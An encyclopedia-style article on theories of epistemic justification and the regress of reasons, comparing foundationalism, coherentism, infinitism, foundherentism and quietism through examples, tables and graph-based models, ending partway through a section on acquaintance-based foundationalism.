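# Theories of epistemic justification sorted by the justifiers they accept: foundationalism, coherentism, infinitism, foundherentism and quietism

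## Justified belief and the regress of reasons

A belief is epistemically justified when it is reasonable to hold given the aim of reaching the truth. "Epistemic" comes from the Greek word for knowledge, and it distinguishes this merit from others a belief may have, such as being comforting. Philosophers who study the structure of justification ask which beliefs depend on others for their justification, and whether any belief can be justified without that support.

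In *The Structure of Justification*, Hasan gives the example of a person who believes that the local bank is closed today. They are justified in believing this because they are justified in believing that today is Sunday and that banks always close on Sundays. They may be justified in believing that it is Sunday because their phone shows the date and they believe that phones are usually right about dates. The belief about phones seems to need a reason too. Philosophers call this series the regress of reasons, and the main theories of the structure of justification differ over whether it ends, circles back on itself or continues without end.

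### Justification, truth and knowledge

To call a belief justified is to evaluate it. Alston (1985), in *Concepts of Epistemic Justification*, tied the evaluation to the aim of "maximizing truth and minimizing falsity in a large body of beliefs". The body must be large because otherwise a person could best meet the aim by believing only what is obvious. Believing something because it makes one happier may be sensible, but it does not serve this aim. Alston also treated justification as a matter of degree, so that more and better evidence makes a person more justified, and "justified" without qualification means justified enough for some standard.

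A belief can be true without being justified. In *The Regress Problem*, Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017) imagine a man whose phobia makes him believe that a poisonous snake is under his bed. Therapy has nearly cured him of this belief when, unknown to him, a snake escapes from the zoo and settles under the bed. His belief is now true, but only by accident, since the phobia was never a good reason for it.

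Most philosophers think a justified belief can be false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Justification* gives the example of a physicist in the late 1700s who understood Newton's arguments and knew that every expert accepted them. The physicist was plausibly justified in believing Newtonian physics, though Einstein would show it to be wrong. Fumerton's *Foundationalism* notes a recent movement, including Clayton Littlejohn and Timothy Williamson, whose members deny that false beliefs can be justified and say that a person is at most excused for holding one. The regress arises on either view, since a true belief still needs something to justify it.

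Knowledge requires more than justification. The traditional account defines it as justified true belief, but a belief can meet that definition by luck. Suppose someone looks at a normally reliable clock that has stopped at three, and it happens to be three o'clock. Their belief about the time is true and they have a good reason for it, but most philosophers would not call it knowledge because they were only lucky to be right. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, many philosophers have treated justification as one ingredient of knowledge among others.

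### Being justified and giving a justification

"Justification" can also mean something a person does, as when they defend a claim to someone who doubts it. Alston complained that philosophers constantly confuse this activity with the state of being justified. A person who sees milk on the table is justified in believing there is milk there, even if they have never defended that belief to anyone. Most of what people know by perception is like this.

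The confusion distorts the regress problem. Atkinson and Peijnenburg tell a second snake story, in which a neighbour reports the escape and the man in the bedroom asks how the neighbour knows. The neighbour has a message from the police, so the man rings the head of police, who heard it from the director of the zoo, who heard it from the curator of the reptile house. The problem concerns what the belief depends on and would exist even if nobody had asked anything, but the story makes it look like a matter of time and patience. Bonjour (1978), in *Can Empirical Knowledge Have a Foundation?*, likewise warns against thinking of the regress as a series in time, as if a person had to state each argument before being justified in the next belief.

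A few philosophers reconnect the state of being justified with the activity of justifying a belief. Adam Leite holds that being justified depends on being able to justify the belief responsibly, partly as an answer to the regress. Perrine, in *Justification, Justifying, and Leite's Localism*, replies that this view still leaves no good answer to a persistent questioner.

### Having good reasons and believing on them

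Two people can have the same good reasons and still differ in whether their beliefs are justified. Turri, in *On the Relationship between Propositional and Doxastic Justification*, describes two jurors who have the same strong evidence that a murder defendant is guilty. Both believe he is guilty, one because of the evidence and the other because the defendant looks suspicious. Both have what philosophers call *propositional* justification, meaning that they have good enough reasons for the claim, but only the first has *doxastic* justification, meaning that her belief itself is justified (*doxa* is Greek for belief).

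Turri argues that a belief based on good reasons can still be unjustified, because the believer may use those reasons badly. Suppose two jurors both know that the defendant had a motive, had threatened the victim, was seen at the scene and left his fingerprints on the weapon. Both infer from these facts that he is guilty, but one uses them badly, trusting the inference only because tea leaves told her that the facts make guilt likely. Someone might object that the tea leaves are an extra, bad reason, so Turri adds a case without one. Two men know that the Spurs will win if they play the Pistons, and that they will play them. Both conclude from these premises alone that the Spurs will win, but one reasons in the ordinary way while the other follows a rule on which any two premises prove any conclusion. The second man's belief is surely unjustified, even though his premises entail it.

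On the usual view, a person believes something for a reason when that reason causes or sustains the belief. An example of Alvin Plantinga's, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, shows that this view needs some qualification. A man suddenly sees Sylvia, believes that he sees her, gets rattled, spills his tea and scalds his leg. He then believes that his leg hurts. His belief about Sylvia helped cause his belief about his leg, but it is not part of his reason for it. Philosophers have proposed several ways to exclude such cases, such as requiring that the reason cause the belief directly, but none has won general agreement.

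### How one belief rests on another

Bonjour deliberately uses a broad account of inference. One belief supports another whenever accepting the first gives a good reason for accepting the second, even if the step is not a strict logical proof. The person does not have to have reached the belief by reasoning. Someone may first believe a thing out of wishful thinking and later hold it only because they see that their other beliefs support it. They also do not have to have spelled out the reasoning. Bonjour was justified in believing that the paper in front of him was the sheet he had typed on the day before, though stating the inference behind that belief would have taken him considerable effort. He requires only that the inference be available to the person and that its availability be, in the end, why they hold the belief.

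To be justified in believing one thing on the basis of another, a person must be justified in believing the other. Most of the regress argument rests on this principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives the example of someone who says that Fred will die soon because he has an untreatable cancer, but who has only a hunch about the cancer. The claim about the cancer then doesn't justify their belief that Fred will die soon, however well that belief follows from it.

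Some philosophers add a more demanding requirement, that the person also be justified in believing that the evidence makes the conclusion probable. A palm reader who infers from Fred's short lifeline that he will die soon seems to lack a justified belief, even if short lifelines do happen to go with short lives. If this requirement holds, a separate regress arises for every link as well as for every reason, since the belief that the evidence supports the conclusion needs its own evidence, and so on. Critics reply that its defenders confuse being justified with being justified in thinking that one is. The regress of reasons arises even without this requirement.

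### The regress argument and its four outcomes

Philosophers have usually put the regress into the form of an argument for basic beliefs, justified beliefs that do not depend on other beliefs for their justification. Hasan's version comes to this:

1. Every justified belief is either basic or has its justification by inference from other beliefs.
2. If it has its justification by inference, the series of supporting beliefs has one of four outcomes:
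   - it stops at beliefs that are not justified;
   - it stops at basic beliefs;
   - it returns to a belief that already appeared in it;
   - it never ends, with a new belief at every stage.
3. A series that stops at unjustified beliefs justifies nothing.
4. A series that returns to its start justifies nothing.
5. A series that never ends justifies nothing.
6. So every justified belief is either basic or depends in the end on basic beliefs.
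7. Some beliefs are justified.
8. So there are some basic beliefs.

A single line of reasons has only four possible outcomes. It can go on forever, loop back on itself, stop at something justified, or stop at something that is not justified. But a belief can rest on more than one line. The belief about the bank rests on a belief about the day and a belief about banking hours, and the two lines might turn out differently. BonJour noticed that the outcomes could be combined in this way, but he set the idea aside because he thought a combined view would in general inherit the objections to each of its parts.

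Each of the three options is rejected for a different reason. To argue against stopping at an unjustified belief, Hasan imagines a man over six feet tall who believes, without justification, that aliens have abducted everyone over six feet. If unjustified beliefs could justify others, he would be justified in concluding that aliens had abducted him, and anyone could justify nearly anything. In a circle, each belief would have to be justified before it could be justified. In an endless series, each belief depends on an earlier one, so justification seems never to get started, and no finite mind could work through infinitely many steps of reasoning.

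Steps 1 to 6 show at most that if any belief is justified, there are basic beliefs behind it. The conclusion that there are basic beliefs also requires step 7, which nearly everyone grants but a radical sceptic does not.

### The ancient sceptics' modes

The regress argument goes back at least to Aristotle, who answered two groups of opponents in the *Posterior Analytics*. One group said that knowledge is impossible, because proofs either go back for ever or stop at unproved principles. The other said that everything can be proved, because proofs may run in a circle. Aristotle replied that some knowledge does not come from proof, and philosophers usually trace the view that there are basic beliefs back to him.

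The sceptics used the same material for the opposite purpose. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, written in the second or third century CE, lists five "modes", or patterns of argument, that lead a person to suspend judgment. A later ancient writer credits them to Agrippa, whose dates are uncertain. Two concern disagreement and the way things appear differently to different observers. The other three form what philosophers now call Agrippa's trilemma. In the mode of infinite regress, whatever someone offers as proof needs a further proof, without end. In the mode of circularity, the proof needs confirmation from the thing it was meant to establish. In the mode of hypothesis, the speaker simply assumes a starting point.

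Sextus argued that if one person may assume something without proof, another has as much right to assume the opposite. If the man at the bank may simply assume that it is Sunday, his neighbour may assume that it is Tuesday. And if assuming helped at all, the man could assume directly that the bank is closed. This mode of hypothesis covers every unproved starting point, whereas the modern argument distinguishes an arbitrary stop from a stop at a belief that is justified without the help of others. Aristotle and the sceptics disagree largely about whether that distinction can be defended.

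Machuca (2015), in *Agrippan Pyrrhonism and the Challenge of Disagreement*, describes the three modes as a web in which a person who escapes one falls into another. Sextus gives the example of a dispute about things people perceive. Someone who tries to settle it by appealing to something else perceived must confirm that too, and so on forever. Someone who appeals to thought, which is also in dispute, must either appeal to further thoughts without end or return to perception, which is circular. Someone who tries to escape by assuming something falls into the third mode, hypothesis.

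Justified belief was hardly a concept of ancient scepticism, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Skepticism*. The sceptics wrote about belief and its suspension, so it would be a mistake to attribute to Sextus the modern conclusion that no belief is justified. Scholars also dispute whether Sextus thought the three kinds of argument were bad. Jonathan Barnes thinks he did, while Machuca thinks he used his opponents' own standards against them without endorsing those standards. Machuca's reading fits better with Sextus's refusal to assert philosophical doctrines.

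### An argument by elimination

The regress argument supports basic beliefs only by ruling out the alternatives. BonJour found it persuasive but pointed out that no argument by elimination is conclusive until someone has examined the remaining option. Each rival theory can also object to the step that rules it out.

Foundationalists accept the argument and its conclusion. Infinitists reject step 5 because they think an endless series of reasons, with no repetitions, can justify a belief. Most coherentists object to step 2, which pictures justification as passing along a line from one belief to the next. They think a belief is justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs that support one another, so there is no line to follow back. A few coherentists reject step 4 and defend circles of reasons, at least if the circle is big enough, and this view is often attributed to coherentists in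 general.

Foundherentists object to the choice in step 1. They hold that a belief can be justified partly by experience and partly by other beliefs, so that it is neither basic nor justified by inference alone. Quietists object to the demand behind step 3 that whatever supports a belief must always have a justification of its own. Sceptics conclude that beliefs resting on something without such a justification are unjustified, but quietists do not.

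The sceptic accepts the three eliminations but denies step 7. To do so convincingly, they must also find something wrong with basic beliefs. Bonjour suspected that this might be possible, and warned that the regress could prove "as lethal to the foundationist as it is to his opponents".

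## How theories are sorted by the justifiers they accept

Textbooks usually sort the answers to the regress into foundationalism, coherentism, infinitism, and the scepticism of those who reject all three. Selim Berker gives this standard list in *Coherentism via Graphs*. Atkinson and Peijnenburg call foundationalism and coherentism the two traditional solutions, and few philosophers treated infinitism as a serious competitor before the early twenty-first century.

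The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* sorts the same three theories by the kind of chain of reasons each requires. Foundationalists require a finite chain that does not repeat, at least some coherentists require a finite chain that repeats, and infinitists require an endless chain that does not repeat.

To classify foundherentism and quietism, we have to look at what a chain of justification ends in as well as its shape. A foundherentist and a coherentist may both accept a web of beliefs that support one another, and disagree only about whether experience must also contribute support. A foundationalist and a quietist may both accept a chain that stops at a belief with no further belief supporting it, but disagree about why it may stop there.

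Abram Demski's essay *Circular Reasoning*, written for the online forum LessWrong, has a longer list. Demski argues that anyone who faces the regress has to accept at least one of five things:

1. some beliefs do not need justification;
2. some justifications do not rest on beliefs;
3. some chains of justification may be circular;
4. some chains may be infinite without repeating;
5. no beliefs are permissible.

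The usual list combines the first two items as foundationalism. Demski's example of a justification that does not rest on beliefs is perception, where the fact that a person has perceived something may justify the belief about it. Demski thinks the difference between such a justification and a belief that needs no justification hardly matters in mathematics, because an axiom can replace a rule of inference and vice versa. It matters more for ordinary beliefs, since seeing that it is raining is not the same as taking it for granted. The fifth item is stronger than scepticism in the sense used here, because a sceptic who thinks that no belief is justified needs a further premise to conclude that nobody may believe anything.

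Demski names four theories that respond to the regress: foundationalism, coherentism, infinitism and foundherentism. Demski describes foundherentism as apparently the most popular, although the standard list leaves it out. Demski does not use the term "quietism", but a quietist would choose the first item.

### Two questions and six answers

Two questions are enough to sort all five theories: what may support a belief without needing support itself, and which structures of inferred support suffice to justify a belief?

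Epistemologists disagree about what, if anything, can justify a belief without itself needing justification. Strict coherentists and pure infinitists say that nothing can, because only beliefs can justify beliefs and every belief needs a reason. Most foundationalists today say that experiences can, while other foundationalists name a special class of beliefs, such as beliefs in self-evident truths. Quietists say that any belief can if nobody has a reason to question it. Foundherentists agree with most foundationalists about experiences, but think that an experience supports a belief only with the help of other beliefs.

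The question about inferred support has three main answers, which can be combined. Foundationalists accept finite chains that end in something basic. Coherentists accept loops or, more often, webs. Infinitists accept endless chains.

The table gives each group's verdict on three combinations of support. An asterisk marks a verdict that some members of the group would dispute.

| Theory | Is basic support alone enough? | Is basic plus inferred support enough? | Is inferred support alone enough? |
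|---|---|---|---|
| Foundationalism | Yes* | Yes, if every line ends in something basic | No* |
| Coherentism | No | Disputed* | Yes, in a loop or web* |
| Infinitism | No* | Disputed* | Yes, in an endless chain* |
| Foundherentism | No* | Yes | No |
| Quietism | Yes* | Yes | Left open* |
| Scepticism | No | No* | No |

Foundationalists usually claim that there are basic beliefs and that every other justified belief ultimately depends on them. Some philosophers make only the first claim, so they can say that a web or an endless chain of beliefs could also justify a belief. Weak foundationalists qualify the first claim. They think that a basic belief has some justification of its own, but not enough until other beliefs fit with it.

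Coherentists disagree about whether experience can help justify beliefs. Those who accept only beliefs as justifiers answer "no" in the middle column, while others let experiences help. A coherentist who required the help of experience, rather than merely allowing it, would also have to change the last column to "no" and would then have the same row as a foundherentist. Infinitists similarly disagree about whether direct support from experience can contribute anything to an endless chain of reasons.

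Susan Haack, who devised foundherentism, held that there need not be any beliefs justified by experience alone. This is weaker than holding that there cannot be any, hence the asterisk. Quietists differ over whether an unquestioned belief is justified or simply does not need to be. If it does not need to be, "yes" is misleading, because the belief is acceptable without being justified. Quietists also have little reason to decide whether a web or an endless chain of beliefs could justify a belief without basic support, since they think no one needs to rely on either.

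Scepticism has an asterisk in the middle column because there are two kinds of sceptic about justification. One thinks no structure would be good enough. The other agrees with the foundationalist that a chain ending in something basic would be good enough, but thinks nothing is basic.

### Beliefs as points, support as arrows

Philosophers often draw the structure of justification as a diagram, with points for beliefs and arrows from each belief to whatever it supports. In the bank example, one arrow runs from "today is Sunday" to "the bank is closed", and another runs there from "banks close on Sundays". Berker recommends that anyone who thinks experiences help to justify beliefs add points for experiences too. On the standard view, no arrow can lead to an experience, because seeing something is not a state that a person holds for reasons.

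Any such diagram with at least one point must contain at least one of the following: a point with no arrow into it, a loop, or an endless path leading backwards. To see why, suppose that every point has an arrow into it. Then we can start at any point, step back along an arrow to a point that supports it, and keep stepping back without ever having to stop. If this walk reaches some point twice, the stretch between the two visits is a loop; otherwise, the walk is an endless path.

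Miao (2023), in *Reducing Causality to Functions with Structural Models*, a work mainly about causation, gives the same three outcomes and matches them to foundationalism, coherentism and infinitism. The result also holds for what lies behind any single belief, since the walk can start at that belief. If the diagram has only finitely many points, the endless path is impossible, so a person with finitely many beliefs must have beliefs that form a loop or that start from something unsupported. Infinitists avoid this by counting reasons available to the person as well as beliefs the person actually holds.

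The theorem is only about arrows, so it cannot show that any of the three patterns justifies anything. It also does not sort the theories by itself. A point with no arrow into it may be an experience, a belief that is justified without support, or a bare assumption, and the diagram looks the same in each case. A foundationalist, a quietist and a sceptic can therefore agree on the whole diagram and disagree about its starting points. The diagram can even put a theory under the wrong pattern. Some foundationalists think that basic beliefs justify themselves, which is naturally drawn as an arrow from a belief to itself, and that is a loop.

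Mullins (2019), in *Infinite Cycles and the Graphical Approach to Epistemic Justification*, sorted theories purely by the shape of the diagram. Mullins asked whether the paths behind a belief are limited in length and whether the diagram has no loops or consists of loops throughout. Crossing the two questions gives a table with four places:

| | Limited paths | Endless paths |
|---|---|---|
| No loops | Foundationalism | Infinitism |
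| Loops throughout | Coherentism | Infinite coherentism |

Infinite coherentism is Mullins's own addition. A ladder that goes up forever, with its two rails meeting at a belief at the bottom, illustrates the idea. If rungs connect the rails all the way up, mathematicians who study infinite diagrams can treat the rails as meeting again at a point at infinity. Going up one rail and down the other then counts as a single infinite loop.

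Mullins's table is precise, but it has no place for foundherentism because the points in its diagrams stand only for beliefs. Quietism would have to share a place with foundationalism. The table also has no place for a diagram with loops in only some parts, although a person's beliefs could easily be like that.

### Joint support

When two beliefs both have arrows to a third, the diagram so far does not show whether they support it separately or only together. Berker gives an example of each. A belief that P and a belief that Q each support a belief that P or Q on their own, but a belief that P and a belief that if P then Q support a belief that Q only together. The bank example is a case of joint support, since knowing that it is Sunday does not help someone who has no idea when banks close.

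Removing one of two supporting beliefs shows whether they support a conclusion separately or jointly. The remaining belief still supports the conclusion if the support was separate, but gives too little support or none if it was joint. A diagram can show joint support as a single arrow with several tails, which mathematicians call a directed hyperedge. A belief's *supporting sets* are the groups of items that support it when taken together. A belief may have several supporting sets, and any one of them may be enough.

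Many philosophers have simplified the regress by combining two supporting beliefs into one, such as "today is Sunday and banks close on Sundays". Every belief then has at most one supporter, so foundationalism becomes a line that stops, coherentism a circle and infinitism an endless line. Berker objects that this makes coherentism look stupid, because it reduces a web of beliefs to a circle.

Suppose someone believes three things about a party: that Ann and Bob came, that Bob and Cal came, and that Cal and Ann came. Any two of these beliefs together entail the third, but no one of them entails another. Berker calls such a trio an *entwined triad*. It contains circles in which each belief gives the next only part of its support, which the simplified picture cannot show. Berker does not think that this pattern justifies beliefs by itself, and it plainly doesn't, since a person could make up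 all three beliefs without having heard anything about the party.

Joint support also makes the foundationalist's requirement stricter than the image of a chain suggests. Ernest Sosa's *The Raft and the Pyramid* (1980) pictures foundationalism as a pyramid of beliefs. The beliefs directly below a given belief must jointly support it, each must itself be justified, and every branch must end. For example, a person might conclude that the bank is closed from their beliefs about the day and about banking hours. If their belief about the day rests on something they saw but their belief about banking hours is only a hunch, they are not justified in believing that the bank is closed.

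Experiences can also be members of supporting sets. Someone sees what looks like a red wall and believes that the lighting is normal, and the two together support the belief that the wall is red. Berker, adapting Anil Gupta's terminology, calls this kind of support the *hypothetical given*, as opposed to the *categorical given*, in which an experience supports a belief without help. An experience that is enough alone stops the regress, but if it works only together with the belief about the lighting, that belief needs support too and the regress continues. A coherentist can therefore let experience contribute to justification without accepting basic beliefs.

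### Support and transfer

An arrow from Q to P in these diagrams often means both that Q supports P, in that Q would be a good reason for P, and that the person is justified in believing P because they are justified in believing Q. In Berker's example, a man believes that he will live for ever and also that he will live for two hundred more years. The first belief entails the second, and so supports it. But he is not justified in believing either, so the first passes no justification to the second.

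One item can support another whether or not either is justified. Justification transfers from one belief to another only when the first is justified and the second is justified because of it. Berker describes this transfer as a flow of justification along the arrow from the first belief to the second.

Berker uses this difference to separate two kinds of coherentist. *Linear* coherentists accept both support and transfer, and think that justification can pass around a loop. *Holistic* coherentists accept only support. They think a belief is justified because of the pattern of support it belongs to, and never because some other belief in the pattern is already justified. Holists therefore agree that the regress of support, which traces what supports a belief and then what supports that, runs in circles. But they deny that a regress of justification, which traces where a belief gets its justification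 from, ever starts.

### A worked example

The differences are easier to see when the theories face the same set of beliefs. Imagine a person who has the following beliefs and no others:

- *a*, that it is raining, rests on the experience of seeing rain.
- *b*, that the street is getting wet, rests on *a*.
- *c*, that God exists, and *d*, that the Bible is true, rest on each other. Demski uses this pair as an example of circular reasoning.
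- *f*₁ rests on *f*₂, *f*₂ rests on *f*₃, and so on without end.
- *u*, that the number of stars is even, rests on nothing.
- *v*, that the number of stars is not odd, rests on *u*.

We can apply a simple rule to them: a belief is justified if it has basic support or if all the members of one of its supporting sets are justified. Suppose that *a* is the only belief with basic support and that a belief can be justified only by this rule. Without that last condition, the rule would not exclude any belief, because declaring every belief justified would be consistent with it.

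In symbols, let *B* be the set of beliefs that have basic support. For any set of beliefs *X*, let

*F*(*X*) = *B* ∪ {*x* : some supporting set of *x* lies wholly within *X*}.

For a set of beliefs *X*, *F*(*X*) is the set of beliefs that the rule makes justified if the beliefs in *X* are justified. *X* obeys the rule when *F*(*X*) = *X*, so that it contains exactly the beliefs the rule makes justified.

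More than one set obeys it. The beliefs *a* and *b* have to be in, and *u* and *v* have to be out. But *c* is in just when *d* is, and each *f* is in just when the next one is. So the loop may be in or out, and the endless chain may be in or out, and it makes no difference to the rule. Exactly four sets obey it:

- {*a*, *b*};
- {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*};
- {*a*, *b*} with every *f*;
- {*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*} with every *f*.

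The smallest set is built up from no beliefs. The rule first adds *a*, because of the experience, then *b*, because *a* is now in the set, and then there is nothing left to add. To find the largest set, we start with all the person's beliefs and remove any that the rule does not allow. The belief *u* goes first, since it has neither basic support nor a supporting set, and then *v*, since its only support has gone. No other belief has to go, because *c* and *d* still support each other and each *f* is still supported by the one behind it.

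Mathematicians call a definition *inductive* if it picks out the smallest set and *coinductive* if it picks out the largest. The usual definition of the whole numbers is inductive, since they are the smallest set that contains zero and, for every number in the set, the next number. A rule like this one always has both a smallest and a largest set, because counting more beliefs as justified never makes another belief lose its justification.

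*A mathematical theory of truth and an application to the regress problem* (2013) applies a smallest set of this kind to an endless regress of statements, each of which entails the one before it. But its construction determines which sentences are true. Applying it to justification would require a separate argument that beliefs become justified by being built up in stages, a claim that infinitists and linear coherentists deny.

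The verdicts on the example are as follows.

| Position | Justified beliefs |
|---|---|
| Foundationalist | *a*, *b* |
| Linear coherentist who accepts a loop of two beliefs | *c*, *d* |
| Pure infinitist | every *f* |
| Foundherentist | none |
| Quietist who sees no reason to question *u* | *a*, *b*, *u*, *v* at least |
| Sceptic | none |
| Someone who accepts basic support, loops and endless chains | *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, every *f* |

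The sceptic reaches this verdict by denying that *a* has basic support. Four sets still obey the rule, but now they are the empty set, the loop, the endless chain, and the loop and chain together. The smallest is the empty set. So a sceptic of this kind and a foundationalist both choose the smallest set that obeys the same rule, and they disagree only about whether anything is basic.

The infinitist may agree with the sceptic that nothing is basic but rejects the smallest set. The largest set doesn't suit a pure infinitist either, because it includes the loop, so a pure infinitist must also ban repetition. A linear coherentist must add a condition that excludes the endless chain. Most linear coherentists would also want a loop of many more than two beliefs.

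A quietist can keep the rule by treating *u* as having basic support, which makes *v* justified too. But quietists who say that *u* doesn't need justification, and so isn't justified, have to reject the rule, because they think *v* may rest on something that is not justified. Few quietists would defend this particular *u*, since most people think there is good reason to question a guess about the number of stars.

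The foundherentist counts no belief in the example as justified because none has support from both experience and another belief. *a* has only an experience to support it, while *c* and *d* have only each other. If *c* instead rests on *d* and one experience, and *d* rests on *c* and another experience, the example has the sort of structure foundherentists have in mind. Yet *c* and *d* are still missing from the smallest set, because each can go in only after the other. A foundherentist can respond by choosing a larger set. It may be better to replace the all-or-nothing rule with one on which justification comes in degrees, so that experience gives each belief a little justification and the other belief increases it.

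Holistic coherentists reject the rule itself. They may well agree that *d* is justified whenever *c* is, but they do not think that *c* is justified *because* *d* is. According to Berker, the two are justified together because whatever makes *d* able to help justify *c* also makes *d* justified. The rule could then be right about which beliefs are justified but wrong about why.

Whichever theory is right, the rule is also too simple because it covers only support, and beliefs can count against each other. Berker sets such conflicts aside to keep the diagrams manageable, but suspects that a good account of coherence will need them. Suppose that *p* and *q* each have basic support, but that being justified in believing either would destroy the justification for the other. Then {*p*} and {*q*} are possible sets of justified beliefs, but neither the empty set nor {*p*, *q*} is, so there is no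 smallest or largest possible set. Any theorist who wants to pick out the justified beliefs by building up from basic support has to say what happens in such a case.

### Pure and mixed theories

The last position in the table of verdicts accepts three kinds of structure. In *Prospects for Peircean Epistemic Infinitism*, Scott Aikin (2009) distinguishes theories that accept only one source of justification from theories that accept several. He classes Peter Klein and Jeremy Fantl as pure infinitists, who hold that only endless series of reasons produce justification. He classes Haack's foundherentism as a mixed theory because it allows both direct justification and justification from coherence.

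Aikin has defended a mixed or "impure" infinitism. On this view, a justified belief rests on an endless chain of reasons, and some beliefs in the chain also have direct support, for instance from experience. Because this direct support can go wrong, it always needs further reasons behind it. Aikin finds a theory of this kind in the early work of the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. Peirce argued in 1868 that every thought depends on earlier ones, but on Aikin's reading he also allowed that the world forces itself on us in experience. Aikin does not think Peirce's version can be saved, because it depends on an early theory of signs that Peirce later revised.

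Whether a theory is pure is separate from how much it requires for justification. One impure infinitist may require an endless chain behind every justified belief and let experience add to it. Another may say that a belief can be justified either by an endless chain or by a chain ending in experience. Applied to the example, the second view gives *a*, *b* and every *f*. The first gives at most the *f*s, because no endless chain lies behind *a*.

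These differences arise partly because infinitists have had two aims. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2018) notes that some want to solve the regress problem, while others want to explain why justification comes in degrees, and that the two projects may need different theories. An infinitist who mainly wants to show that further reasons always make a belief better justified has no obvious need to deny that a shorter chain can justify it to some extent.

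Coherentists can mix structures as well. Berker describes a view on which some beliefs are justified by belonging to a coherent set, and others outside the set are justified by ordinary inference from them. For example, someone might believe an obscure consequence of a theory and never use it to support anything else. That belief isn't part of the coherent set, but it seems justified if the theory is.

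*Inferential, Coherential, and Foundational Warrant* argues for a mixture of three sources of warrant, its term for roughly what is here called justification. Inferential warrant is what a belief gets from other warranted beliefs that support it, and foundational warrant is warrant that does not come from other beliefs. A belief has coherential warrant if it is consistent with a large system of warranted beliefs, or at least not improbable given them, which is a weaker condition than the mutual support that coherentists usually describe. The paper concludes that a true account of the structure of knowledge must include all three, and that only foundherentism and a weak version of foundationalism can do so.

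BonJour objected that combined views would in general inherit the difficulties of their parts. In the example, someone who accepts every structure does inherit them, because that person must defend the loop and the endless chain as well as the basic belief. But a foundherentist who requires experience and mutual support together does not have to defend *c* and *d* as they stand in the original example, with only each other for support, or show that the experience behind *a* is enough without any other belief.

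## Foundationalism: justified beliefs that need no other beliefs

Foundationalists hold that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, and that every other justified belief ultimately depends on these. In *Foundationalism*, Howard-Snyder (2012) calls the first claim Minimality and the second Exclusivity.

A basic belief may also have support from other beliefs. Howard-Snyder imagines hearing a baby cry nearby while a reliable informant reports that a baby is crying in the next room. The belief that a baby is crying then rests partly on a belief about what the informant said, but it is still basic because the sound alone would have justified it.

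A basic belief may also need other beliefs to exist. Nobody can believe that they have a headache without some grasp of what headaches are, and that grasp probably involves many other beliefs. Sosa argued from this dependence that no belief can be basic. Howard-Snyder accepts the dependence but denies that it has anything to do with justification. For example, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone's belief that they believe it is raining can be true only if they have a belief about rain, but it can be justified even if their belief about rain is not.

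Foundationalists do not have to say that basic beliefs are certain, either. Smithies (2014) points out in *Can Foundationalism Solve the Regress Problem?* that the theory concerns where justification comes from and leaves open how strong it is.

### Three accounts of how a basic belief gets its standing

Some foundationalists say that basic beliefs justify themselves. A belief cannot support itself by being a premise in an argument for itself, but something about the belief, such as its content, could more plausibly be enough to make it reasonable. Timothy McGrew's example is a person who attends to a pain and thinks "I am experiencing this", where "this" picks out the pain itself. The person could not have formed that belief without having the experience, so understanding the belief is enough to see that it is true. However, the belief contains no information about what sort of experience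 "this" is, and it is hard to infer from it any belief that does.

Poston, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalism*, describes a cruder version of foundationalism on which simply holding a perceptual belief, such as that there is a red disk ahead, justifies it. What the person sees does not count as a reason. Since such beliefs can be false, Poston thinks it would be arbitrary to accept them for no reason.

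On a different account, basic beliefs support others while being neither justified nor unjustified themselves. They are therefore not basic in the usual sense, which requires justification. The account also has to explain why they can support other beliefs when a mere hunch cannot. Its defenders may answer that a hunch is unjustified, whereas these beliefs are not open to assessment at all. But if Howard-Snyder is right, every belief is either justified or unjustified. He suggests that a mental state can be justified or unjustified when being in it commits a person to the truth of something. Imagining life as a ski bum involves no such commitment, but believing always does. Quietists defend starting points that are neither justified nor unjustified, and a later section covers their case.

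Most foundationalists now say that something other than a belief justifies a basic belief. It may be an experience, a direct awareness of some fact, or the way the belief came about. A pain, for example, is neither justified nor unjustified, so it needs no justification and the regress can stop there. This account works only if a pain can support a belief without being a claim about anything. Wilfrid Sellars's dilemma, which a later section covers, challenges this assumption.

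### What different foundationalists count as basic

Descartes wanted foundations that could not be mistaken. On one definition, a belief is infallible if a person's holding it guarantees that it is true. The beliefs that one exists and that someone has beliefs both meet this definition. A. J. Ayer argued that very few others could, because when believing something and its being true are separate states of affairs, the belief could always occur without the fact. The definition also counts some lucky guesses as infallible. A true theorem could not have been false, so a person who guessed that it was true would hold an infallible belief even if the theorem were too complicated for them to understand. Foundationalists who want infallible foundations therefore need to restrict themselves to necessary truths that a person can simply see to be true. Poston quotes some of Leibniz's examples, such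 as that white is not black and that three is one and two.

Many philosophers also counted beliefs about one's present experience as foundational. Someone who suspects that a red light is shining on a white disk can still be sure that the disk looks red. David Armstrong doubted that people can be sure even of their own experience. He argued that being in pain is different from being aware of it, so a person whose pain is gradually fading may briefly think they still feel it when it has gone.

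Even if these beliefs are certain, they leave out the physical world, the past and other people. Descartes tried to recover these by proving that a good God exists, and phenomenalists by analysing statements about physical objects as complicated statements about sensations. Few philosophers think either attempt worked. Some foundationalists still insist on certainty because of an argument by C. I. Lewis. He reasoned that if a claim is only probable, it is probable given some further information. If that information is also only probable, it depends on more information, and unless we reach a certainty the original claim is never acceptable. This is the regress argument with probability in place of justification. Mark Pastin replied that a statement might have some probability of its own, without getting it from anything else. A foundationalist who allows basic beliefs at all has little reason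 to deny that some could be uncertain.

**Direct awareness.** Bertrand Russell held that people are directly aware of, or "acquainted with", some things. Acquaintance differs from belief, because a person in pain who becomes engrossed in a conversation may stop being aware of the pain for a while but might still believe that it is there. On Fumerton's version, someone is justified in believing that they are in pain when they are acquainted with the pain, with the thought that they are in pain, and with the fit between the two. He includes the fit because a person could be acquainted with a precise shade of fuchsia but be so bad at naming colours that their belief about it was a lucky guess.

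Foundations of this kind include a person's present experiences and simple necessary truths. Fumerton also allows some false beliefs, because he thinks acquaintance with one fact may justify belief in a very similar one, as when someone mistakes an itch for a mild pain. But most acquaintance theorists exclude all claims about the past and the physical world. Since present experiences become past in an instant, this leaves a very small base for everything people ordinarily think they know.

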